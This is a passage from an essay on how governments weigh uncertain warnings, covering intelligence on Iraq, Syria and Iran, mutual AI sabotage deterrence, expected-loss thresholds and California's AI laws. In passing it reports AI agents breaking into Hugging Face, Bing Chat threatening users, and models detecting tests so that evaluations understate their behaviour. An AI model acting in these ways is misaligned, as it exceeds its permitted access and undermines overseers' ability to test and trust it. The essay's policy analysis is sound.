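The officials at the 2008 briefing insisted that they believed the reactor was for weapons, even though they gave this last judgment a low confidence rating. The reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so they could think of no other use for it. But they hadn't found a plant for extracting the plutonium or any work on a bomb, so their conclusion rested mostly on inference, and they rated their confidence accordingly.

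Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". In a sense they had said so, but with low confidence. Perhaps he took this to mean they doubted it. Zenko suggests the low-confidence rating was not decisive, because Bush worried most about the consequences of attacking another Muslim country. Bush rejected the strike that his vice-president, Dick Cheney, wanted, and planned to expose the reactor at the UN and press Syria to dismantle it. Israel saw the reactor as a threat to its existence and destroyed it from the air on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

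The two governments agreed on what the building was but acted differently because they had different things to lose. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Nobody has publicly identified the weapons programme it would have supplied. Syria had demolished and buried the ruins, and the White House (2008) said this cover-up had strengthened its belief that the reactor wasn't peaceful. Analysts had reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's secrecy, but this time they had stronger evidence because they had photographs of what Syria was hiding.

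No war followed. The Americans kept quiet for seven months, partly so that Assad would not feel forced to retaliate.

### Iran, 2025–26

In the Iranian case, the reassurance came from American agencies. On 25 March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told a Senate committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She also said its uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons, as Gandhi reported in *Iran not pursuing nukes, but uranium stockpile at its highest, says Gabbard*.

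The IAEA's findings were also mixed. On 31 May it reported "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. But it concluded that Iran had run such a programme until the early 2000s. Iran had also cleaned up suspect sites and failed to give technically credible answers about traces of uranium there (IAEA 2025). On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations.

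The dispute was about whether Iran had decided to build a nuclear weapon. Nobody seriously disputed that it could. It had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. With further enrichment, that was enough for as many as ten bombs. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported that American analysts thought Iran could build a weapon in three to six months if it chose to. Israel said that Iran was moving towards a bomb, and attacked on 13 June. Four days later a reporter reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony. He replied that he didn't care what she had said and thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. Gabbard then stressed how quickly Iran could build one. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites.

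The next dispute was over how much damage the bombs had done. Trump said they had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, but the Defense Intelligence Agency first assessed that they had set it back by a few months. Fortune (2025) reported that Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium beforehand and that its centrifuges were largely intact. American estimates later settled at nine months to a year for Iran to build a bomb, which would mean the strikes had added three to nine months. In August the defense secretary dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, citing a loss of confidence. Whatever the real reason, analysts may now hesitate to write down unwelcome damage estimates.

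On 28 February 2026 the US and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Some members of the US administration said the aim was to set back a nuclear weapons programme, while others said it was to pre-empt a missile attack, Fortune (2026) reported. In March Gabbard submitted written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the earlier strikes, according to Hall and Schneid (2026). But in the version she read out, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage" to its nuclear sites. The difference between pre-emptive and preventive force depends on whether a threat is imminent. Roll Call (2026) reported that Gabbard declined to tell senators whether Iran had been an imminent nuclear threat.

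Slattery and colleagues reported in May that the new war hadn't changed the estimate of nine months to a year, partly because American attacks had concentrated on other targets. Their sources may not know everything. Israel has killed leading nuclear scientists, for instance, and it is hard to say how much time that adds.

The strikes made it harder to find out what Iran is doing. The day before Israel first attacked, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June but never did. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month but have not seen Iran's stockpile since the June 2025 strikes. Iran says talks on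 monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president threatens to attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The US, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

No evidence has come out that Khamenei had ordered a bomb, so the March 2025 assessment that he had not still stands, though it would be hard to test now. Seventeen months after the June strikes, Iran was not known to have built a weapon. This is consistent with the estimate of nine months to a year, which counts from the day Iran decides to build one. Politicians and journalists often treat such estimates as if the country had already decided.

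### What leaders do with a warning

American intelligence did much better over Ukraine. From November 2021 the US warned its allies that Russia was preparing a large invasion. It shared unusually detailed evidence with them and published some of it, including troop numbers and a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack. Britain believed the warning, but France and Germany largely didn't. General Thierry Burkhard, who commanded France's armed forces, later said French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. The French could see the same troops but thought they were there to apply pressure, and memories of Iraq made American claims less persuasive. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly asked for calm, partly because panic was hurting the economy. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, while the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in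 Kyiv. The disclosures didn't deter Vladimir Putin, but they undermined his pretexts for war and probably helped the allies agree on sanctions within days. American agencies were wrong, however, to expect Kyiv to fall quickly.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq intelligence failure for the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the agencies' view of Saddam Hussein made weak evidence look strong. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain but not led them to the opposite conclusion. Richard Betts had argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes usually happen when leaders ignore or reinterpret what analysts tell them. Together, these arguments suggest that the prior beliefs of analysts and leaders affect their conclusions more than the evidence does.

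Trump's decision in 2025 fits this claim best. He dismissed the assessment five days before the strikes, so we don't have to infer his beliefs from the decision they are meant to explain. The French and German reaction to the warnings about Ukraine fits too. Iraq is less clear, because American leaders and analysts shared the same suspicion and it is hard to tell whose mattered. Jervis himself doubted that intelligence had much influence on the decision to invade.

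The Syrian case counts against the claim. Bush had already fought one preventive war, his vice-president wanted another strike, and the evidence for a reactor was excellent, yet he refused to attack. Iraq may have changed his beliefs about intelligence, but that would mean beliefs do respond to evidence, at least to a disaster. What each leader stood to lose also mattered, apart from what he believed about the facts.

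Erik Dahl studied warnings that worked. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. The United States had plenty of general warnings of war with Japan before Pearl Harbor. Before Midway, codebreakers could tell Admiral Chester Nimitz where the Japanese would attack and roughly when, and Nimitz trusted them. Dahl concluded that a warning needs to be specific and to reach a leader who is willing to listen. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto reached a compatible view in *Warning about War* (2020), arguing that who gives a warning and how receptive the audience is matter as well as what it contains.

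The recipient's willingness to believe a warning seems to matter more than how specific the warning is. The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine were about as specific as such warnings get, and Paris and Berlin still doubted them. In January 1994 the commander of UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, reported that an informant had told him about hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsis. His superiors in New York refused to let him raid the arms caches, and the genocide began in April.

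A specific warning can also be false. Curveball described mobile laboratories in great detail, and in February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his claims to the Security Council. Doubts about Curveball had already spread inside the agencies, but nobody told Powell. Dahl's two conditions help explain which warnings leaders act on, but not which warnings are true. Someone who wanted to start a conflict over AI could invent a date, a building and the name of a model, and would be most likely to convince a leader who already feared the other country.

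### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain decisive superiority or risk losing control of the AI. If every state expects this, none should dare to seek such superiority. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The possible responses range from espionage and covert sabotage to open attacks on data centres.

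Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation largely exists already, and want governments to make it more stable. States could, for instance, say in advance what they would respond to, and keep large data centres away from cities. One attraction of the idea is that a government that believes the warnings about AI could restrain one that doesn't. But it would have to make the kind of judgement that American agencies made about Iraq, Syria and Iran, probably with less evidence.

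A state would first have to work out what the other state's data centre was for. Satellites can find a large one, but the same computers can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The absence of power lines helped reveal the purpose of Syria's Al Kibar reactor, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model would not obviously lack anything that an innocent one has. Advanced chips, like Iraq's aluminium tubes, are ambiguous evidence because they have more than one use. Analysts who ask only whether the chips *could* train a dangerous model will always find that they could.

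Other signs are just as ambiguous. A company may stop publishing its research because it has made a breakthrough or because it wants to protect ordinary commercial secrets. It may tighten its security to hide a project or to keep out thieves, as safety researchers have long urged. A rival that treats secrecy as evidence of guilt is likely to suspect companies that have ordinary reasons for it. The rival could also misread an accident. If OpenAI's test agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might well have mistaken the break-in for American sabotage.

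The state would also have to judge how far along the project was. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic with the company's consent, could estimate only roughly how fast its models were improving. Foreign spies would seldom get that kind of access, though they wouldn't have to accept redactions. A good estimate of speed still wouldn't show what the other government meant to do with the result. In Syria and Iran, too, analysts knew much more about equipment than about intentions.

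Finally, the state would need to estimate whether sabotage would work. In 2007 the CIA's deputy director told the White House that sabotaging the Syrian reactor, a single building, would probably fail. The components of an AI project are easier to replace or copy than a reactor, since a trained model is a set of files. The damage might also be harder to assess than it has been in Iran.

Critics of the proposal have focused on these problems. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual, so nobody can say exactly when a rival has crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state watching chips and power stations could miss a breakthrough in methods, or attack over one that hadn't happened. In *Seeking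 Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas the proposal calls for threatening to strike first, possibly at a nuclear-armed country.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never depended on perfectly clear lines, and that the alternatives look worse. This seems right for the developer. A government that might face sabotage has a reason for caution even if it can't tell exactly what would provoke the sabotage. But the same vagueness makes it harder for the other side to decide when to attack, and a false alarm on that side could start a war. States could reduce the danger by agreeing to inspections, which would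 take them much of the way towards a treaty.

One obvious place to draw the line is where AI takes over AI research. METR already attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, and no state is known to have responded with sabotage. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because human researchers still play a large part. Rivals may also have considered the development harmless, not known how far it had gone, or been too far behind to risk a conflict.

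A successful attack could also make the next judgement harder. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme, although the attack is often cited as a case where preventive force worked. That programme surprised American analysts in 1991 and made them so suspicious in 2002. A government whose AI project survived sabotage would have similar reasons to continue it in secret, somewhere foreign analysts were less likely to look.

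## Deciding how much proof is enough

Surveys, evaluators and spies can give a government an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and some idea of how far to trust it, but the government still has to decide whether the estimate is high enough to act on. A 2% chance of disaster may justify an expensive law, or may not justify even a cheap one, depending on how bad the disaster would be and how much the law would help.

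### A simple rule

Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *r* the share of the risk that a measure would remove, and *C* the cost of the measure, which the state or others pay whether or not the warning is true. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. The measure reduces it by p × L × r, so on average it is worth having if

p × L × r > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (L × r).

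Suppose a measure costs $200 billion and removes a fifth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss. If the warning were certain to be true, the measure would save $20 trillion on average, which is 100 times its cost. The measure is therefore worth its cost if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true.

A loss of $100 trillion is a little less than the world economy produces in a year. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a loss of that size is equivalent to fewer than 10 million deaths, which is near the low end of what counts as a catastrophe.

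| Case | Cost | Loss | Share of risk removed | Action pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 billion | $100 trillion | 20% | 1% |
| Measure costs ten times as much | $2 trillion | $100 trillion | 20% | 10% |
| Measure works a tenth as well | $200 billion | $100 trillion | 2% | 10% |
| Much smaller disaster | $200 billion | $1 trillion | 20% | Never |
| Cheap reporting duty that helps a little | $100 million | $100 trillion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
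| Extinction, at $10 million per life | $200 billion | $80,000 trillion | 20% | About 0.001% |

Public argument is mostly about *p*, the probability of catastrophe, but a tenfold error in *r*, the share of that risk a policy would remove, matters just as much. Nobody knows whether a testing requirement would remove a fifth of the risk from AI or a fiftieth, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate it.

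Experts who disagree about *p* can still agree on what to do if their estimates are on the same side of the threshold. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. With a threshold of 1%, they should disagree about the $200 billion measure. But even the sceptics should want a measure with the same effect that cost less than $24 billion, and even the worried group should oppose one that cost $5 trillion. Finding a cheaper measure may therefore do more to settle the policy dispute than further argument about the odds. Similarly, when states pool expert probabilities, the choice of average matters only if the threshold lies between the results.

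### What the rule leaves out

A government can often wait and learn more before it acts, but the rule treats the decision as now or never. Suppose *p* is 2%. Acting now costs $200 billion and has an expected benefit of $400 billion, for a net gain of $200 billion. Suppose also that a study would establish within a year whether the warning is true. A government that waits has a 98% chance of finding the warning false and spending nothing, and a 2% chance of finding it true and acting. If the measure would still remove a fifth of the risk by then, waiting has an expected net gain of $396 billion, nearly twice that of acting now. If the delay halved the measure's effect, the expected net gain would be $196 billion, slightly less than that of acting now.

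This is probably the best argument for patience, but it holds only if a study can settle part of the dispute. Answering even one of the best questions from the adversarial collaboration would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

Waiting is also a bad idea if the harm can't be undone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if you may learn more later, you have a reason to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. For example, once a company has published a model for anyone to download, no government can get every copy back. The argument applies equally to the state's own irreversible measures, such as bombing a data centre.

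Adding up costs and benefits doesn't show who pays and who gains. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its government counted only a quarter of the $100 trillion loss, because the rest would fall on foreigners, its threshold for the $200 billion measure would rise from 1% to 4%. Within the country, AI companies and their customers would pay immediately, while the benefit would go to everyone, including people not yet born. A measure can easily pass the test and still be unfair to a company whose models were never dangerous.

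Measures also create risks. In the late 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham but can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning. As Hansen and Tickner relate in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the Department of Agriculture settled for less nitrite, combined with an additive such as vitamin C that blocks the harmful compounds. With AI, the worry is that slowing down careful developers would give careless ones the lead. If a measure removed 20% of the risk but added back 15%, *r* would be only 5% and the threshold would be 4%. If it added back more than 20%, no value of *p* would justify it.

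The rule works worst when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Anyone can multiply a one-in-a-billion chance by enough future lives to justify spending almost anything. A government could ignore probabilities below some limit, though any limit is a bit arbitrary, or it could insist on a mechanism that experts can examine. It could also point out that the proposed measure might itself have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and that nobody can tell which chance is larger. This problem matters less for AI than for many other far-fetched dangers, because even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about one in 800.

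### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is the best-known attempt to decide in advance which side bears the *burden of proof*, and how strong its case must be, before the state acts. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the rule above, since *p* can be far below 100% and still justify action. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further and put the burden on whoever proposes a new activity. Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle this strong forbids everything, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks.

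The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes resistance to the precautionary principle partly to vested interests worried about short-term costs, and partly to scientists who want very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He borrowed an illustration from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, in which an emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price concluded that those who dismiss the danger from AI must meet a far higher standard of proof than those who warn of it, and he criticised the journal *Nature* for calling such warnings fearmongering.

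It is right to take the risk seriously, which mainly means investigating it. But an emergency room and a court differ both in the harm they are trying to prevent and in the harm a false alarm does. Keeping a healthy patient in for tests wastes a few hours, while a wrongful conviction may take years of someone's life. A big enough danger reduces the proof needed for every measure, but a halt to AI development will still require much more proof than a reporting duty.

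### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide which side carried the burden of proof on AI, though he didn't put it in those terms. The legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control, and it would have let the attorney general hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. It would also have required safety tests and yearly outside audits, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

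Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it might miss small specialised models that were just as dangerous while holding large ones to strict standards even for basic tasks.

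Newsom thus put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters without saying what evidence would be enough. He also didn't estimate in his message what the bill would cost or how much risk it would remove. Senator Scott Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The objection about model size was fair, and Wiener could have amended the bill to meet it, but a demand for an unspecified amount of further evidence is much harder to satisfy.

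### Evidence first, or rules that produce it

The veto is one of the main examples in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. They argue that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them have worked for the industry or taken its money. Events without precedent leave no evidence until they happen, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

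Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. For example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registering models, documenting risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully met nine of these goals by February 2025, and the US had fully met one.

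Critics usually object that such rules burden developers and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the large companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. They add that if the resulting evidence later persuades politicians to go further, it will have served its purpose.

The opposing position comes mainly from a group of researchers around Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. In a 2024 essay that Casper and colleagues quote, the group wrote that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the essay didn't disclose. The group disclosed such ties in 2025, when it set out its position in more detail. It wanted evidence to be credible and useful for choosing a response, and it wanted governments to focus on *marginal risk*,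 the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine. It acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used uncertainty to delay regulation, and concluded that policy should help produce evidence faster. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, track harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. It also wanted them to strengthen defences that would be useful anyway, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials.

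By 2025 the two sides were therefore much closer than their slogans. Both wanted more disclosure and incident reporting, and both would ask for stronger evidence before a ban. They still differ mostly in emphasis and in how far they would compel companies rather than encourage them. Casper and colleagues are more convincing on process rules, because a measure that imposes a light burden needs little evidence to justify it, even if it removes little risk. But nearly all the biases they list make AI look safer than it is, and they don't mention that donors who are already worried about AI risk fund some of the research on it. Neither side says what a government should do if the process rules are in place, the evidence remains ambiguous, and only a measure that imposes a heavy burden would help.

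### How California answered the veto

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out that June, with Bommasani as one of its two lead writers. The report took no position on any bill, but it argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases, not only observed harm. It gave the example of a nuclear weapon, which people can reliably predict would do great damage without watching one explode.

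Bommasani and colleagues also supplied something like the trajectory analysis that Newsom had asked for. In February 2025 Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping novices make weapons, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks. This was good evidence of rapid change, but it came mainly from the companies' own reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommended "trust but verify", with disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

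Wiener then rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around these recommendations, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far below the harm most of the warnings describe. No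 provision requires a model to meet a safety standard before release. In Casper and colleagues' terms, SB 53 is almost entirely process regulation. Newsom accepted a weaker case for it than he had wanted for SB 1047, or at least a similar case for a much less demanding law.

The first big test of California's AI safety law came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law didn't cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is partly because of the law's definitions. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and deceiving the developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So a law meant to produce evidence didn't require a report on some of the most informative evidence of the year. Wiener called the narrower law a mistake.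 Reporting duties are most useful when they cover near misses, which airlines routinely report.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). State agencies had until 16 November to recommend what to do about mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Although the break-ins killed no one, they seem to have shifted the burden of proof more in a few months than the experts' report had in a year.

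### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose those thresholds, which is perhaps the most important decision. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies deciding how much risk the public should bear. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and other people should decide how much of it is acceptable. For nuclear power, he suggested a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

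Extinction forecasts can be compared on the same scale. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, or almost 400 expected deaths a year per million people, nearly four times Starr's ceiling. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, or about 50 expected deaths, which is below the ceiling. A ceiling for ordinary accidents is presumably too lax for an accident that would kill everybody at once.

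The space shuttle shows why an organisation under pressure to launch shouldn't be the only one judging the risk. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they describe nuclear safety thresholds as the product of broad democratic deliberation. The US had a commercial nuclear power station in 1957, but its nuclear regulator didn't adopt formal safety goals until 1986. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that companies use both "existential" risk and a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards. But anyone who really expects extinction has a reason to want *higher* standards. The arms race argument is the one that weakens standards, because it makes every safeguard seem to help a rival. Their central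 point still holds. Even a company with excellent estimates has no particular right to decide what chance of death other people should accept.

### How often precaution turns out to be needless

If most precautionary measures turned out to be mistakes, a government would have good reason to demand more proof. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's series *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Hansen and Tickner looked for such mistakes, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "false alarms", "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms. Most came from a handful of works, several of them by well-known critics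 of regulation.

In the study, a case counted as a false alarm only if the authorities had imposed a measure and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no government had acted on, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers. Only four met the definition: the 1976 swine flu programme, American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case of a crop disease, which did much less damage than feared.

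Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that the researchers had called many uncertain risks "real" on doubtful grounds, such as treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other people might sort the cases differently. Four false alarms in 88 cases is not the rate at which precaution fails, because the 88 include unsettled cases and cases without a measure. Without those, there are four false alarms and roughly 30 real risks, so the share is closer to one in eight. Even that share covers only measures that someone had already called needless. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced" goes further than such a sample allows.

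Applying the result to AI would be riskier still. Most of the cases concern chemicals, food and health, where scientists can follow exposed people or test animals for decades. A mistaken warning about AI takeover might stay among the unsettled cases permanently, because humanity's survival wouldn't refute a forecast like Hubinger's. The measures in the sample were also mostly narrow, and people could often switch to a substitute, as they could from saccharin to other sweeteners. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute. The sample also contains no wars. A count of false alarms in national security would have to include the Iraq War, which cost far more than all four of Hansen and Tickner's cases combined.

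### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

The parties can avoid some of these arguments by deciding what evidence would justify action before anyone knows whether that evidence will appear. A *trigger* is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed response. Bommasani's group favors such if-then arrangements because people who disagree about when evidence of danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

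The warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 is an example of a trigger that worked. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid in December 2024. It was around 60 metres across, big enough to destroy a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Astronomers had agreed years earlier that the International Asteroid Warning Network would notify the world if an object of more than 10 metres had an impact probability above 1%. The estimate passed 1% in late January 2025, and the network sent its notification within days. The probability peaked at about 3% on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week.

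This rise and fall is normal. Early observations show only that an asteroid will pass somewhere through a long strip of space. If the strip is a million kilometres long, every point in it is equally likely, and the Earth is inside it, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%, because the Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres across. If better observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to just over 3%. If they shorten it again and the Earth is now outside, the chance falls to zero. About 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss, so the astronomers hadn't made a mistake when this one missed.

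The trigger could be set as low as 1% partly because the notification cost almost nothing. It also helped that separate groups in the US and Europe calculated the probability from shared observations, and that nobody stood to lose billions if it rose.

AI companies set capability thresholds, promising stronger safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These thresholds led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But the company that would have to pay for the safeguards usually tests the model itself, and it can rewrite the threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, which makes such changes more embarrassing but doesn't prevent them.

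The measurements are also worse for AI. "We can't rule it out" is much vaguer than 1.3%, and METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company hadn't declared crossed. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often tell when someone is testing them, so a test may underestimate what they would do outside it. Further tests of AI may never settle the matter in the way that further observations of an asteroid's path eventually will. Triggers could still be useful. A government could write one into law, have independent testers apply it, and attach a response with a burden small enough to tolerate many false alarms. But a precise condition may miss what people fear, as one of the researchers interviewed in 2025 warned about red lines.

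### Compton's limit

In one famous story, a scientist set a limit on the acceptable risk of ending the world. During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes what is known about their decision. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled that Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's main laboratories, told her he would not have gone ahead if the calculations had put the chance above about three in a million, but they put it slightly lower.

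Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and said ignition was "simply impossible". Compton lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it, which is weak evidence for her version. Perhaps Bethe and Compton were describing the same calculation, and Compton attached a number to the small chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

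Compton thought that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than a real chance of ending humanity, so he set a strict limit of three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance of killing everyone equals an expected 7,000 deaths. The sceptics' estimate for AI, 0.12%, is 400 times Compton's limit, but the two figures aren't really comparable because the physicists had a well-tested theory to calculate with and AI forecasters have nothing like it. When physicists later argued about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, Adrian Kent proposed that experts with no stake in the experiment should help agree on the acceptable risk well in advance. In 1945 a few scientists and officials made that decision in secret, and the public heard about it many years later.

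## Choosing a measure and finding the legal power for it

A government that has seen enough proof still needs a law that lets it act. Few countries have one written for dangerous AI models, so officials in a hurry tend to use older laws written for other purposes. Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law against ChatGPT in 2023. In the same year, President Biden made AI developers report on their largest models under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to take two frontier models off the market in one evening.

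### The order of 12 June 2026

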